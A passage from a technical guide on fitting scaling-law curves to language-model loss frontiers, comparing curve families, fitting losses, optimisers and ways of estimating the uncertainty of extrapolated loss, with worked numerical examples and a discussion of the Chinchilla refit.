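| 10^26 | 1.880 | 1.960 | 1.848 |

Up to 10^22 FLOPs, both second-order curves stay within 0.015 nats of the saturating one, a gap smaller than the seed noise in the simulation, but the two bend in opposite directions. With the higher floor, γ is about +0.005 and the local exponent rises from 0.18 at 10^18 FLOPs to 0.27 at 10^22. With the lower floor, γ is about −0.003 and the exponent falls from 0.16 to 0.11 over the same range. By 10^26 FLOPs, their forecasts differ by 0.11 nats.

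Here the curve whose reducible loss falls fastest forecasts the highest total loss, because its irreducible loss is higher. A positive γ therefore doesn't mean a more optimistic forecast.

### Curves with a ceiling or with breaks

M4 has both a floor, E, and a ceiling, L0. When the loss is close to L0, the denominator in its formula is close to zero and the curve is nearly flat. As the loss falls towards E, the local exponent rises to α and M4 behaves like a saturating power law. The formula gives compute as a function of loss, so except in special cases the forecaster has to solve for the loss numerically.

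Because M4 starts flat, it can fall slowly, then quickly, then slowly again on linear axes, which M1, M2 and M3 cannot do. Caballero and colleagues show this from the derivatives. M4 cannot rise with compute, and when κ is positive its local exponent can only increase.

M3 usually means E + A·(C + d)^(−α), which has four constants and an exponent of α·C/(C + d). It is flat only on logarithmic axes, at budgets far below d. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the same label for A·(1/C + d)^α, which starts as a power law and levels off at A·d^α.

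For language models the ceiling is far above the frontier, but it can still affect the curve's shape. A model that gives every token in a vocabulary of 32,000 the same probability has a loss of ln 32,000, or 10.37 nats. With κ = 1 and a floor of 1.82, the local exponent rises from 0.80α at one end of the simulated frontier, where the loss is 3.49, to 0.96α at the other, where the loss is 2.14. A ceiling could therefore produce a visible bend over four orders of magnitude.

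BNSL's exponent starts at c0, changes by c1 around the first break, at d1 FLOPs, and changes again around each later break. The middle 80% of a change takes place over a factor of 81^f in compute, which is 81 when f is 1 and 3 when f is 0.25. Past its last break, BNSL is an ordinary saturating power law again, whereas a second-order curve keeps bending.

With a single break, BNSL's exponent can change in only one direction. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that BNSL can fit any smooth curve if it has enough breaks, but they find that a few are often enough for real scaling data. BNSL and UNSL are the only curves here that can fall, rise and fall again. If BNSL's exponent after the last break is negative, the loss rises without limit.

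The full UNSL formula adds parts for overfitting and for badly set hyperparameters, such as too high a learning rate. A forecaster can drop both parts for well-tuned runs that never repeat data. If a single power-law component then remains, the formula reduces to the last row of the first table. Without breaks, that row is the same as M4 with κ = 1 and M = L0 − E.

In UNSL, loss follows a BNSL in any one input when the others stay fixed. The frontier doesn't necessarily follow a BNSL, because model size and data both change along it.

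### Surfaces in which model size and data interact

The Chinchilla surface adds a capacity penalty, A/N^α, and a data penalty, B/D^β. Several other surfaces apply a further function F to the sum of these penalties, Z, so that L = F(Z). The effect of model size then depends on the amount of data.

If F is increasing, the lowest loss at any budget occurs where Z is lowest, so F has no effect on the best model size. Zhao and Ren prove that N* then remains an exact power law in compute. The lowest Z at each budget is K·C^(−p), with p = αβ/(α + β), just as for the Chinchilla surface. The frontier is therefore

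L* = F(K·C^(−p))

This is a saturating power law whenever F is a power plus a constant. Interaction between N and D alone does not bend the frontier.

| Surface | Formula | Constants | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | E + Z | 5 | Saturating power law, exponent p |
| Kaplan | [(Nc/N)^(αN/αD) + Dc/D]^αD | 4 | Pure power law, exponent αN·αD/(αN + αD) |
| Skaling | E + Z^k | 6 | Saturating power law, exponent k·p |
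| Farseer | E + size term + data term whose size and exponent depend on N | 9 | Generally not a saturating power law |
| *Practical Scaling Laws* | E + (L0 − E)·h/(1 + h) | 8, with L0 known | M4 with κ = 1 if overfitting is negligible |

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues introduced the Skaling formula in *Skaling* (2026). They tested for interaction by estimating how much the benefit of a larger model changes with the amount of data. On an additive surface, this change is exactly zero. On the Farseer grid, a public set of 404 language-model runs, they found that increasing model size and data together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. Their formula reproduces this when k is below 1, and their fits to that grid and to their own runs gave values of k between 0.31 and 0.45.

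Frontier points alone cannot determine k, because it only multiplies the frontier's exponent. Evidence for interaction has to come from models that are far too large or far too small for their data. But including k changes a surface fit's forecast, because it changes the estimates of the other constants. On the Farseer runs, the additive surface has a floor of 0.45 and implies a frontier exponent of about 0.13, while Skaling has a floor of 0.03 and an exponent of about 0.07. On Videau and colleagues' own runs, switching from the additive surface to Skaling lowers the floor from 1.75 to 1.14 and the exponent from about 0.16 to 0.10.

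They do not conclude that the Farseer loss would really fall almost to zero. A smaller k and a higher floor both make the loss fall more slowly at large scale, and none of their runs was large enough to tell the two apart.

In the Farseer law, the coefficient and exponent of the data term both vary with the number of parameters. The loss is therefore not a function of a sum of separate parameter and data terms, and the forecaster generally has to find the frontier numerically by trying many model sizes at each compute budget.

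In *Practical Scaling Laws*, h is a sum of three penalties: a/N^α for capacity, b/T^β for the number of examples seen, and c·N^γ/D^δ for overfitting. T includes repeated examples, while D counts only unique ones. When the overfitting term is negligible, h has the same form as Z and the frontier is M4 with κ = 1. That frontier approaches a saturating power law once the loss is far below L0.

When the amount of unique data is fixed, the overfitting term makes the frontier level off above E, because beyond a certain model size, making the model larger raises the lowest loss it can reach, however long it trains. A developer who starts repeating data at the largest budgets could therefore see the frontier flatten early and mistake the limit of the dataset for the entropy of the text.

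### Why a frontier may bend

The simplest cause is that the reducible loss contains several power laws. Zhao and Ren derive this for an idealised model that captures the patterns in its data in order of importance, up to a limit that depends on its size. Its capacity penalty is approximately the sum of three power laws, a main term and two corrections, one positive and one negative, that fade faster than the main term. Training on several domains, such as web text and code, adds further terms if the model learns the domains at different rates.

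If all the terms are positive, the local exponent can only fall as compute grows, because the fast-shrinking terms become negligible and leave the slow ones. The change is usually very gradual. For two power laws, the middle 80% of the change takes 19 orders of magnitude of compute if their exponents differ by 0.1, and nearly four if they differ by 0.5.

The wrong choice of model sizes can have the same effect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) considers a developer who follows Kaplan's allocation when the true loss surface is Chinchilla's. The loss above the floor is then no longer an exact power law in compute, as it would be under Chinchilla's allocation. With N growing as C^0.73, the capacity penalty falls as C^(−0.25) but the data penalty falls only as C^(−0.08). The data penalty therefore makes up a growing share of the loss above the floor, and the curve flattens.

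A local exponent that rises with compute must have another cause. The rise can come from Zhao and Ren's negative correction, in which case the exponent may overshoot its final value before settling. It can also come from a ceiling, as in M4, or from a fit that sets E too high, as seen with the second-order curves. The positive γ in *RoboJEPA* therefore cannot come from a sum of positive power laws above the fitted floor, although it might disappear if the fit used a lower floor.

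The best model size, N*, can also bend away from a power law. In Zhao and Ren's analysis, a mix of capacity terms with different exponents pushes the optimum towards larger models as compute grows, and a mix of data terms pushes it towards more data. When the two effects cancel, N* follows a straight line on logarithmic axes while the loss frontier still bends, so a straight plot of model size is poor evidence that the loss follows a saturating power law.

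Untuned hyperparameters can produce the same effects. Zhao and Ren show that if a developer tunes the learning rate at one scale and then keeps it fixed, the extra loss grows roughly with the square of the distance between the fixed setting and the best one. The best learning rate tends to change as a power of model size, so that distance grows in proportion to log compute, and the extra loss grows roughly with the square of log compute. A second-order law can fit much of this extra loss, and γ would then reflect the developer's tuning.

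A learning rate tuned on small models inflates the losses of large ones, which flattens the frontier. Tuning on large models makes the frontier too steep, as the badly tuned small models in Kaplan's set-up did. Fixed settings can also bias the fitted exponent for model size, which comes out too high if they do more harm as the number of tokens grows than as the model grows.

The most direct test is to retune a few models at each end of the range and see whether the bend shrinks. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* uses whole training curves instead. It rescales the loss curves of different model sizes to see whether they coincide, and proves that they can do so only if the frontier minus its floor is a power law. A real bend is therefore unlikely if the curves coincide, but if they don't, the models may just have been trained for the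 wrong number of tokens.

### How much flexibility to allow

Flexible curves can fit shapes in real scaling data that a saturating power law cannot. Caballero and colleagues point to double descent, where performance gets worse with scale before it improves again, and to arithmetic tasks, where performance improves suddenly after a long flat stretch. BNSL can fit both, and they report that it extrapolates better than M1 to M4 on most of their tasks. Zhao and Ren's derivation also gives a reason to expect some curvature in ordinary loss at the scales of pilot runs. If that curvature is real, fitting a saturating power law will give the wrong E and exponent.

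Much of this case concerns other kinds of data, though. A frontier records the best loss at each budget, so it should not rise with compute if the developer has trained the models well. If a fitted BNSL rises along the frontier, the more likely explanation is a few bad runs at the largest budgets. Language-model losses are far below L0 even in small pilot runs, so long flat starts occur mostly in task scores.

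Flexible curves are also least constrained beyond the data, where the forecaster needs them, and no curve can locate a break that lies there. Lee and colleagues note that a flat stretch at the end of the data is ambiguous, since the curve may be near its floor or about to drop. If the last points rise, BNSL extends the rise indefinitely. Lee and colleagues' own method is trained on artificial curves with random breaks, but when the last observed stretch is falling, they train it to expect no further breaks, because almost anything could happen after one.

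Even a gentle bend inside the data may be impossible to describe in detail. A floor plus three power laws has seven constants, and Zhao and Ren prove that if the data follow a single power law, even perfect measurements leave at least two of them undetermined. Fixing the gaps between the exponents reduces the number of constants to five, but when the range is short, the precision of their worst-determined combination still falls with the square of the range's width on a log scale. Zhao and Ren recommend either a wider range of pilot runs or a saturating power law whose exponent describes only the local slope. Their proofs concern loss as a function of model size, but the algebra is the same for compute.

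Liu and Gore fix the frontier's exponent at 1/6, following their theory, and estimate only the floor and the coefficient. Their curve has an R² of 0.995 on 18 frontier points drawn from 323 training runs. This close fit is only weak evidence for the exponent, because changes in the floor and the coefficient can make up for a slightly wrong one.

The number of frontier points also limits which curves can be fitted. Five budgets cannot determine the six constants of a BNSL with one break, and ten leave little to average out the noise. The second-order law allows for a bend by adding only one constant to the usual three, but it assumes that the bend continues at the same rate at every larger budget. In the example with the higher floor, the local exponent rises from 0.27 at the end of the data to 0.32 two orders of magnitude beyond it, and the fitted data contain no evidence for or against that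 increase.

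## Fitting a curve to the frontier points

After choosing a candidate curve, a forecaster finds the constants that bring it closest to the frontier points. A fitting loss defines what counts as close, and an optimiser searches for the constants that minimise that loss. Mistakes in the choice of loss or in the optimisation are hard to see on a plot, because curves with quite different constants can pass almost equally close to the same points.

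The examples below reuse the simulated sweep's five frontier points, which have losses of 3.468, 2.952, 2.564, 2.322 and 2.165 at 10^18, 10^19, 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOPs. The true frontier has a floor of 1.817, an exponent of 0.178, and a loss of 1.96 at 10^24 FLOPs.

### Choosing the fitting loss

Residuals can be measured in nats or as differences in log loss, which for small residuals are approximately errors as a fraction of the loss. Least squares in nats suits noise of the same size at every budget, while least squares on log loss suits noise proportional to the loss and gives less weight to points with high losses. In the example, fitting log loss gives an error of 0.02 nats at 10^18 FLOPs 39% as much weight as the same error at 10^22.

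Czech and colleagues examined the residuals of six real isoFLOP experiments and found no strong evidence that the noise varied with the compute budget, which favours residuals in nats. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, report an anecdotal impression that log residuals extrapolate better. Both could be right, because log residuals give the smallest models less influence, which helps if the formula describes those models poorly, regardless of how the noise varies.

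Guessing the loss floor E, subtracting it, taking logs and fitting a straight line gives noisy points too much weight. With E at 1.8, noise of 0.02 nats is 1.2% of the reducible loss at 10^18 FLOPs but 5.5% at 10^22, and ordinary regression weights both points equally. Li and colleagues advise against this kind of transformation, though they found it in many papers. Barkeshli and colleagues add that it requires an extremely accurate E, which is rarely available before the fit. Leaving E out can also distort the fit, and for six Pythia models it changed the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two and the mean squared error by almost a factor of ten.

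The most common alternative to squared error is the Huber loss. For a residual r and a threshold δ, it is

½r² if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) otherwise

so a large error counts in proportion to its size and not to its square. This corresponds to noise in which large errors are more frequent than under a normal distribution. Hoffmann and colleagues used log residuals with δ = 10^(−3), and many later papers copied them.

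That threshold is very small. A log residual of 0.001 is about 0.0025 nats at a loss of 2.5, so if the seed noise is 0.02 nats, only about 10% of residuals are small enough to be squared. In practice, the fit minimises absolute errors. With hundreds of runs, this helps protect against outliers. With five points and three constants, a least-absolute-error curve generally passes exactly through three of the points, and its distance from the other two has little effect on the fit.

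| Fitting loss | α | E | Forecast at 10^24 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, loss | 0.167 | 1.80 | 1.97 |
| Squared error, log loss | 0.170 | 1.82 | 1.97 |
| Huber, log loss, δ = 10^(−3) | 0.177 | 1.84 | 1.99 |

The Huber curve passes within about 0.002 nats of four of the five points and misses the fifth, at 10^19 FLOPs, by 0.026 nats. That point does have the largest error, but the other four also contain errors, and the curve fits those errors almost exactly.

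Other researchers use much larger thresholds. *Practical Scaling Laws* sets δ to 0.05, and *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) sets it to 0.1 and also trims runs with large residuals. At these values, ordinary seed noise stays in the squared part of the loss and only gross failures lose influence. That seems better when fitting a handful of frontier points. For surfaces fitted to hundreds of runs, there is some evidence for the small threshold. Hoffmann and colleagues found that larger values made the fit follow the small runs too closely and predict larger held-out runs poorly. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) tried thresholds from 10^(−2) to 10^(−6) and kept 10^(−3) because it gave the best R². Held-out error is a better basis for choosing the threshold, because R² on the fitted runs only measures how closely the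 curve follows them.

Points can also have different weights. The standard weight is one over the noise variance, so the average of four seeds counts four times as much as a single run. Without repeated runs to measure the noise, equal weights are a reasonable default. A forecaster who wants to give the largest budgets extra weight should decide this before seeing the forecast.

### Solving for the floor and the coefficient

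For a saturating power law, least squares in nats hardly needs an optimiser. Write the curve as

L = E + R·z, where z = (C/10^18)^(−α)

so that R is the reducible loss at 10^18 FLOPs. Once α has a trial value, every z is a known number and the curve is a straight line in z. Ordinary linear regression then gives the best R and E:

R = Σ(z − z̄)(L − L̄) / Σ(z − z̄)²

E = L̄ − R·z̄

where a bar denotes a mean. For α = 0.16, the five values of z are 1, 0.692, 0.479, 0.331 and 0.229, with a mean of 0.546. The mean loss is 2.694. The two sums are 0.6454 and 0.3785, which give R = 1.705 and E = 1.763. Repeating this for other values of α shows where the fitting loss is lowest:

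| Trial α | R | E | Sum of squared residuals | Forecast at 10^24 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.188 | 1.239 | 0.00859 | 1.79 |
| 0.14 | 1.817 | 1.639 | 0.00168 | 1.90 |
| 0.16 | 1.705 | 1.763 | 0.00048 | 1.95 |
| 0.167 | 1.673 | 1.799 | 0.00039 | 1.97 |
| 0.18 | 1.620 | 1.860 | 0.00066 | 1.99 |
| 0.20 | 1.553 | 1.937 | 0.00215 | 2.03 |

The best-fitting exponent is about 0.167, but nearby exponents fit almost as well. The curves for 0.16 and 0.18 have floors almost 0.10 nats apart, yet they differ by at most 0.015 nats at the five budgets, which is less than the seed noise. A higher exponent makes the reducible loss shrink faster, and a higher floor compensates. The data therefore determine a combination of the floor E and the exponent α much better than either one alone.

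The usual coefficient A trades off with α even more strongly. Between the same two curves, A rises from about 1,290 to 2,820, because A is the reducible loss at a budget of one FLOP. R changes by only 5%, which is another reason to measure compute relative to a budget inside the data.

*Predict before you train* (2026), a study of particle-physics models, shows the same trade-off in real runs. Its best fit put the floor at the lowest value the search allowed, 10^(−12). Refitting with least squares, with a robust loss or on 80% subsamples put the floor anywhere between 0 and about 0.2. The quality of the fit barely changed, because the data exponent changed to compensate. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) argues that the floor and the shape of the curve are a single degree of freedom, so a fitted floor does not measure the irreducible loss.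 At the least, a forecaster should report the fitted floor E with the exponent from the same fit, and should not present E as the entropy of the text.

### Variable projection

The method above, which solves for some constants exactly while searching over the others, is called variable projection. Czech and colleagues apply it to the Chinchilla surface, which is linear in E, A and B once α and β have trial values. Their version, VPNLS (variable projection with non-negative least squares), works as follows:

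1. Lay out a grid of trial pairs (α, β), for example 32 by 32.
2. For each pair, calculate N^(−α) and D^(−β) for every run, and solve for E, A and B by least squares, with none of them allowed to be negative.
3. Keep the pair with the smallest sum of squared residuals.
4. Refine α and β with a local optimiser, repeating the linear solution at every step.
5. Solve for E, A and B one last time.

The advantage comes from the shape of the fitting loss near its minimum. The condition number is the ratio of the loss's curvature in the steepest direction to its curvature in the flattest. In a noise-free example with unequal exponents, Czech and colleagues found a condition number of about 3.5×10^11 when searching over all five constants. The steep directions were mostly α and β, and the two flattest were almost entirely A and B. An optimiser can therefore settle the exponents and stop before it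 has found the coefficients, because the loss is barely improving. When they solved for E, A and B exactly and searched only over α and β, the condition number was about 11.

Searching over two constants also allows a much finer grid. With 1,024 starting points, the search can try 32 values of each exponent, compared with only four values of each constant in a five-constant search.

Without noise, both kinds of search recovered the constants far more precisely than forecasting requires. They differed more in the noisy simulations described earlier. A five-constant search used the same squared-error objective as VPNLS and a grid of starting points, but not the Chinchilla paper's logarithmic form. Its largest error in the size exponent was 74%, compared with 34% for VPNLS.

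Variable projection suits several of the frontier curves. With it, a saturating power law needs a search over α alone, a second-order power law needs a search over its local exponent and γ, and a BNSL with one break needs a search over four constants instead of six. Variable projection does not suit M4, because the loss appears on both sides of its formula.

Mlodozeniec and Frei point out that the method does not apply directly to a Huber loss on log residuals, because the logarithm removes the linearity. The method also doesn't make the minimum any sharper, though it finds it more reliably, so E and α still trade off against each other.

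### Starting points and stopping rules

Other fitting losses need a general optimiser. The Chinchilla formulation searches over e = ln E, a = ln A and b = ln B, which keeps E, A and B positive, and calculates the predicted log loss as

ln(exp(e) + exp(a − α ln N) + exp(b − β ln D))

A curve fitted to the frontier has one term in C instead of separate terms in N and D. The optimiser is usually L-BFGS, which follows the slope of the fitting loss downhill and estimates the curvature from recent steps. Because it can end in a local minimum, Hoffmann and colleagues ran it from a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the best result.

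The starting point can change the fitted constants. When Li and colleagues started from the published Chinchilla constants, the search on the Chinchilla data ended almost where it began, although the full grid found a lower fitting loss. Starting from someone else's constants can therefore appear to confirm them. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) used basin-hopping, which makes random jumps between local minima, and reached a low fitting loss with far fewer L-BFGS runs than with random starts.

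When the frontier points are at evenly spaced budgets, finding a good starting exponent takes little computation. Zhao and Ren take differences between successive losses, which cancels the floor E. In the example, the differences are 0.516, 0.388, 0.242 and 0.157. Fitting a straight line to their logarithms gives α ≈ 0.176, and linear regression then gives E and R.

An optimiser can stop too early when the fitting loss is very small. By default, L-BFGS-B in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, stops when no component of the gradient exceeds 10^(−5), or when a step improves the fitting loss by less than about 2×10^(−9) of its value, or of 1 if the loss is below 1. Below 1, both rules therefore depend on the absolute scale of the loss. A Huber loss with δ = 10^(−3) is usually far below 1, and its minimum in the five-point example is about 9×10^(−6). Averaging the loss over 240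 runs instead of summing it leaves the minimum in the same place, but lets the optimiser stop where the slope of the summed loss is 240 times steeper. The remedy is to sum over runs or multiply the loss by a large constant.

Mlodozeniec and Frei tested such searches on four published sets of runs. A search from 3,125 starting points ended with a fitting loss between 2% and 180% above the true minimum. Some of this excess may come from the stopping rule rather than the grid, since they averaged the loss over runs and kept SciPy's default settings.

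To find the true minimum, they rewrote the curve using R and e^(−α) in place of A and α, so that every prediction increases with every constant. Within any box (a range for each constant), the lowest and highest predictions then occur at two of the corners, which gives a lower limit on the fitting loss inside the box. Their algorithm discards each box whose limit is worse than the best fit so far and splits the others. It stops when no remaining box could improve the fit by more than a chosen tolerance. This takes more computation than L-BFGS, but it guarantees a fit within that tolerance of the best one in the range searched.

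### The Chinchilla refit

The most consequential known fitting error is in the Chinchilla paper. Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original losses, so they recovered them from a published scatter plot. They converted the PDF to a vector format and read each point's model size and compute from its position, and its loss from its colour. The colour scale had 256 shades, which limited the precision of the losses to about 0.01 nats. Their main refit left out the five outliers described earlier.

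They then minimised the same Huber loss, summed over the runs, from the same starting grid. In the table, the last two rows come from applying the frontier formulas to the constants, and ± marks one standard error.

| | Published | Published, unrounded | Refit, 240 runs | Refit, 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 ± 0.03 | 1.89 ± 0.04 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482 ± 125 | 463 ± 145 |
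| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085 ± 1,293 | 12,530 ± 61,650 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 ± 0.02 | 0.345 ± 0.018 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 ± 0.02 | 0.452 ± 0.054 |
| Frontier exponent | 0.154 | 0.155 | 0.178 | 0.196 |
| Frontier loss at 10^24 FLOPs | 1.91 | 1.90 | 1.96 | 2.00 |

The fivefold change in B mostly reflects the trade-off between the floor and the exponent. At 10^11 tokens, the floor plus the data penalty is 2.00 with the unrounded published constants and 2.01 with the refitted ones. The two surfaces differ more at larger scales, where the floor matters more.

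Besiroglu and colleagues also measured how much of the poor fit came from rounding. They converted the Huber loss into a probability distribution and compared log likelihoods, where higher is better. The rounded constants scored 562, the unrounded ones 838 and the refit 880. Rounding caused most of the visible misfit, but the remaining gap of 42 is overwhelming evidence against the published fit. The original authors confirmed that averaging the Huber loss had stopped their optimiser early, which also made their bootstrap intervals far too narrow.

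The last column shows that even with a Huber loss, including the five outliers (2% of the data) raises the forecast at 10^24 FLOPs by 0.04 nats. The choice of fitting loss can matter as much. In the comparison by Czech and colleagues described earlier, switching from least squares to a Huber loss lowered the floor by 0.08 nats, while switching to squared error on log loss lowered it by only 0.01.

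### Fitting the frontier alone or all the runs

Frontier points violate several assumptions of ordinary curve fitting. Because there are few of these points, the fit can't average out much noise, and it is hard to tell which points are wrong. Selecting minima also biases the points downward. If this bias lowers every point equally, it doesn't show up in the residuals, so no choice of fitting loss can correct it.

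Points from the same training run are not independent either. If a forecaster reads 300 losses from each of five training curves, least squares treats them as 1,500 separate observations, and the standard errors could be too small by a factor of up to about 17, the square root of 300. The run that covers the longest stretch of the frontier may also supply the most points, and so have the most influence on the fit. Keeping one point per run, or giving each run the same total weight, is safer.

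Fitting a surface to all the runs avoids having to select minima and uses far more data. With noise of 0.02 nats, the five-point fit above has a standard error of about 0.08 for E, compared with 0.03 for a surface fitted to the 240 Chinchilla runs. But part of that precision comes from assuming how loss behaves away from the frontier, and runs far from the frontier can distort the fit. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* obtained a stable fit only after removing the runs with the least data, whose losses were still falling when training ended.

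For a loss forecast, it makes sense to fit both the surface and a frontier-only curve. If the separately estimated frontier points show no trend in their residuals from the surface's frontier, the surface is probably the better source for E and the exponent. If they do show a trend, the frontier-only fit has the advantage of not depending on the form of the surface, though it is less precise.

### Checking the residuals

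For a least-squares fit of a saturating power law, the signs of the residuals reveal whether the optimiser finished. At a true minimum with E above zero, the residuals must change sign at least three times from the lowest budget to the highest, because the three constants can remove any simpler pattern. In the worked example:

| α | 10^18 | 10^19 | 10^20 | 10^21 | 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
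| 0.10 | +0.041 | −0.025 | −0.056 | −0.014 | +0.055 |
| 0.167 (best) | −0.004 | +0.014 | −0.011 | −0.005 | +0.006 |
| 0.20 | −0.022 | +0.035 | +0.009 | −0.005 | −0.018 |

The first row is positive at both ends and negative in the middle, which means the curve bends too little and its floor is too low. The last row has roughly the opposite pattern because the floor is too high. A pure power law fitted to losses that level off leaves the same U shape as the first row, and further optimisation will not remove it.

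The size of the residuals also helps check the fit. With five points and three constants, the best fit implies noise of about 0.014 nats (the square root of 0.00039/2), which is consistent with the true value of 0.02. If the residuals are much larger than the spread between repeated seeds, the curve may be wrong or the runs may be badly trained. If they are much smaller, the curve may have too many constants or the points may come from the same few runs.

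Small residuals are weak evidence that a forecast is accurate. In the example, leaving out the point at 10^18 FLOPs gives a nearly perfect fit to the other four, with no residual above about 0.002 nats. But the exponent rises from 0.167 to about 0.198 and the floor from 1.80 to 1.90, which raises the forecast at 10^24 FLOPs from 1.97 to 2.00. Leaving out the point at 10^22 instead lowers the forecast to 1.92. Refitting without each point in turn takes seconds, and here it changes the forecast more than switching between the three fitting losses did.

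## How uncertain the extrapolated loss is

Refitting the curve with each frontier point left out in turn gives a rough idea of how uncertain a forecast is, but it mixes errors with different causes. The usual intervals cover only some of these causes, and a very narrow interval may leave out the largest source of error.

### Four sources of error

Four things make the extrapolated loss uncertain. The first is run noise, the variation that comes from training the same model with another seed or from luck in tuning it. The second is incomplete optimisation, where the search for the curve's constants stops before it reaches the lowest fitting loss. The third is undetermined constants, such as E and α, which can change a lot while the curve still fits about equally well. Finally, the true frontier may not have the shape of the fitted curve.

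Three points would be enough to find the three constants of a saturating power law if the curve had the right form and the losses contained no noise. With noise, the constants are uncertain, and the forecast error is roughly the noise multiplied by a factor that depends on the budgets and the distance to the target.

| Interval | Run noise | Incomplete optimisation | Undetermined constants | Wrong curve |
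|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the best fit | Yes | No | Yes, near the best fit | No |
| Bootstrap (refits to resampled runs) | Yes | No | Mostly | No |
| Certified band (all fits close to the best) | No | Yes | Yes, up to a chosen tolerance | No |
| Bayesian interval (a prior updated by the data) | Yes | Depends on the method | Yes | Only for curves in the prior |
| Conformal interval (errors of past forecasts) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the past cases are comparable |

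### How errors grow with distance

The growth is easiest to derive for a straight line. Let u be log C, and let y be the log of the loss for a pure power law, or of the reducible loss if the floor is known. With K budgets whose mean is ū, least squares gives

slope = Σ(u_j − ū)·y_j / S, where S = Σ(u_j − ū)²

The fitted line passes through the mean of the data, so the forecast at a target u* is ȳ + slope·(u* − ū). Substituting the slope turns this into a weighted sum of the measurements, Σ h_j·y_j, with weights

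h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S

As Lourie and colleagues point out, an error of ε at budget j therefore shifts the forecast by exactly h_j·ε. If the errors are independent and all have standard deviation σ, the forecast has a standard deviation of

σ·√(1/K + (u* − ū)²/S)

Far from the data, the uncertainty in the extrapolated loss grows in proportion to the distance in log compute, and it is smaller when the budgets are more widely spread. For a target of 10^24 FLOPs, five evenly spaced budgets (in log compute) from 10^18 to 10^22 give a standard error of 1.34 times the noise in each point. Placing all five between 10^20 and 10^22 raises the multiplier to 1.95, even though their average is closer to the target.

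Fitting a floor changes the weights. The next table lists them as the amount a one-unit error at each budget moves the forecast at 10^24 FLOPs. For the saturating power law, the weights are a linear approximation around the least-squares fit to the five simulated points.

| Budget with the error | 10^18 | 10^19 | 10^20 | 10^21 | 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (log loss) | −0.60 | −0.20 | +0.20 | +0.60 | +1.00 |
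| Saturating power law (loss) | +0.47 | −0.82 | −0.56 | +0.38 | +1.54 |

The largest budget has the most influence on the extrapolated loss, whether the fit is a line or a saturating curve. Points in the middle of the range matter little for a line but a lot for a saturating curve, because they help determine how much it bends.

This affects how a developer should divide the tuning effort. Lourie and colleagues work through a plan for four evenly spaced scales and a target one step beyond them. The extrapolated line then gives the losses at the four scales weights of −½, 0, ½ and 1, so the plan puts most of the compute at the top and leaves a single run at the second scale. That makes sense when the loss floor is known, but when it isn't, an error at the second scale can substantially distort the extrapolated loss.

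The random error also grows differently once the floor is part of the fit. Here are the standard deviations of the two forecasts, as multiples of the error in one point:

| Target (FLOPs) | Extrapolation distance | Straight line | Saturating power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 10^23 | 10 | 1.05 | 1.41 |
| 10^24 | 100 | 1.34 | 1.92 |
| 10^26 | 10,000 | 1.95 | 2.75 |
| No limit | – | No limit | 3.98 |

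The last column levels off because, with enough compute, the predicted loss approaches the floor, E, and the error in the forecast approaches the error in E. That error is about 0.08 nats when the noise is 0.02 nats. At 10^24 FLOPs, the standard error of the forecast is 0.038 nats, which gives a 90% range of 1.90 to 2.03. If the floor were known exactly, the standard error would be 0.008 nats.

In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren draw a forecast band that widens with distance, but they hold the floor fixed. In this example, a band drawn that way leaves out most of the uncertainty.

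The range also assumes that the forecaster knows the noise level from repeating runs with different seeds. Otherwise, the forecaster must estimate it from the residuals, and fitting three constants to five points leaves only two degrees of freedom for that. These residuals happen to underestimate the noise, but allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate still widens the range to about 1.89 to 2.05.

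### The floor in repeated samples

Lourie and colleagues tested this on real runs by fitting a scaling law to each of several independent samples, with 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed well near the data, but the estimates of E varied widely, so the curves diverged at larger scales. All the runs used the same random seeds, so the differences came mainly from which hyperparameter settings each sample happened to contain. New seeds would probably have increased the differences.

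Uncertainty about the floor can reverse a comparison between two designs. Lourie and colleagues compared models that normalise their internal signals before each block (pre-norm) with models that do so afterwards (post-norm). Post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm at scales beyond those they trained when each design had its own floor, but not when the two shared one. They trusted the comparison near the scales they had trained more, and there pre-norm did better.

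Tuning luck is also one-sided, because an incomplete search can only leave the loss too high. An interval symmetric around the forecast cannot represent this error. In their analysis, which ignores seed noise, the expected gap between the best of M random settings and the true optimum shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. Matching the gap that 100 runs leave when two hyperparameters matter would take about 14 runs if only one mattered and about 860 if three did.

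### Bootstrapping the runs

A bootstrap simulates repeating the whole study. The forecaster draws runs at random from the original set, with replacement, until the new set is the same size, then repeats every later step and records the forecast. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 90% of the forecasts form a 90% interval.

Resampling the frontier points directly is quicker but works badly when there are few of them. Five draws from five points give at most three distinct points 58% of the time. A saturating power law can usually fit three points exactly, and fewer than three are not enough to determine its constants. This method also treats each minimum as a plain measurement, so the interval ignores uncertainty about which run is best.

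It is better to resample the runs and rebuild the envelope each time. A run that supplies several frontier points should be included or left out as a whole, along with any cooldown branches from it.

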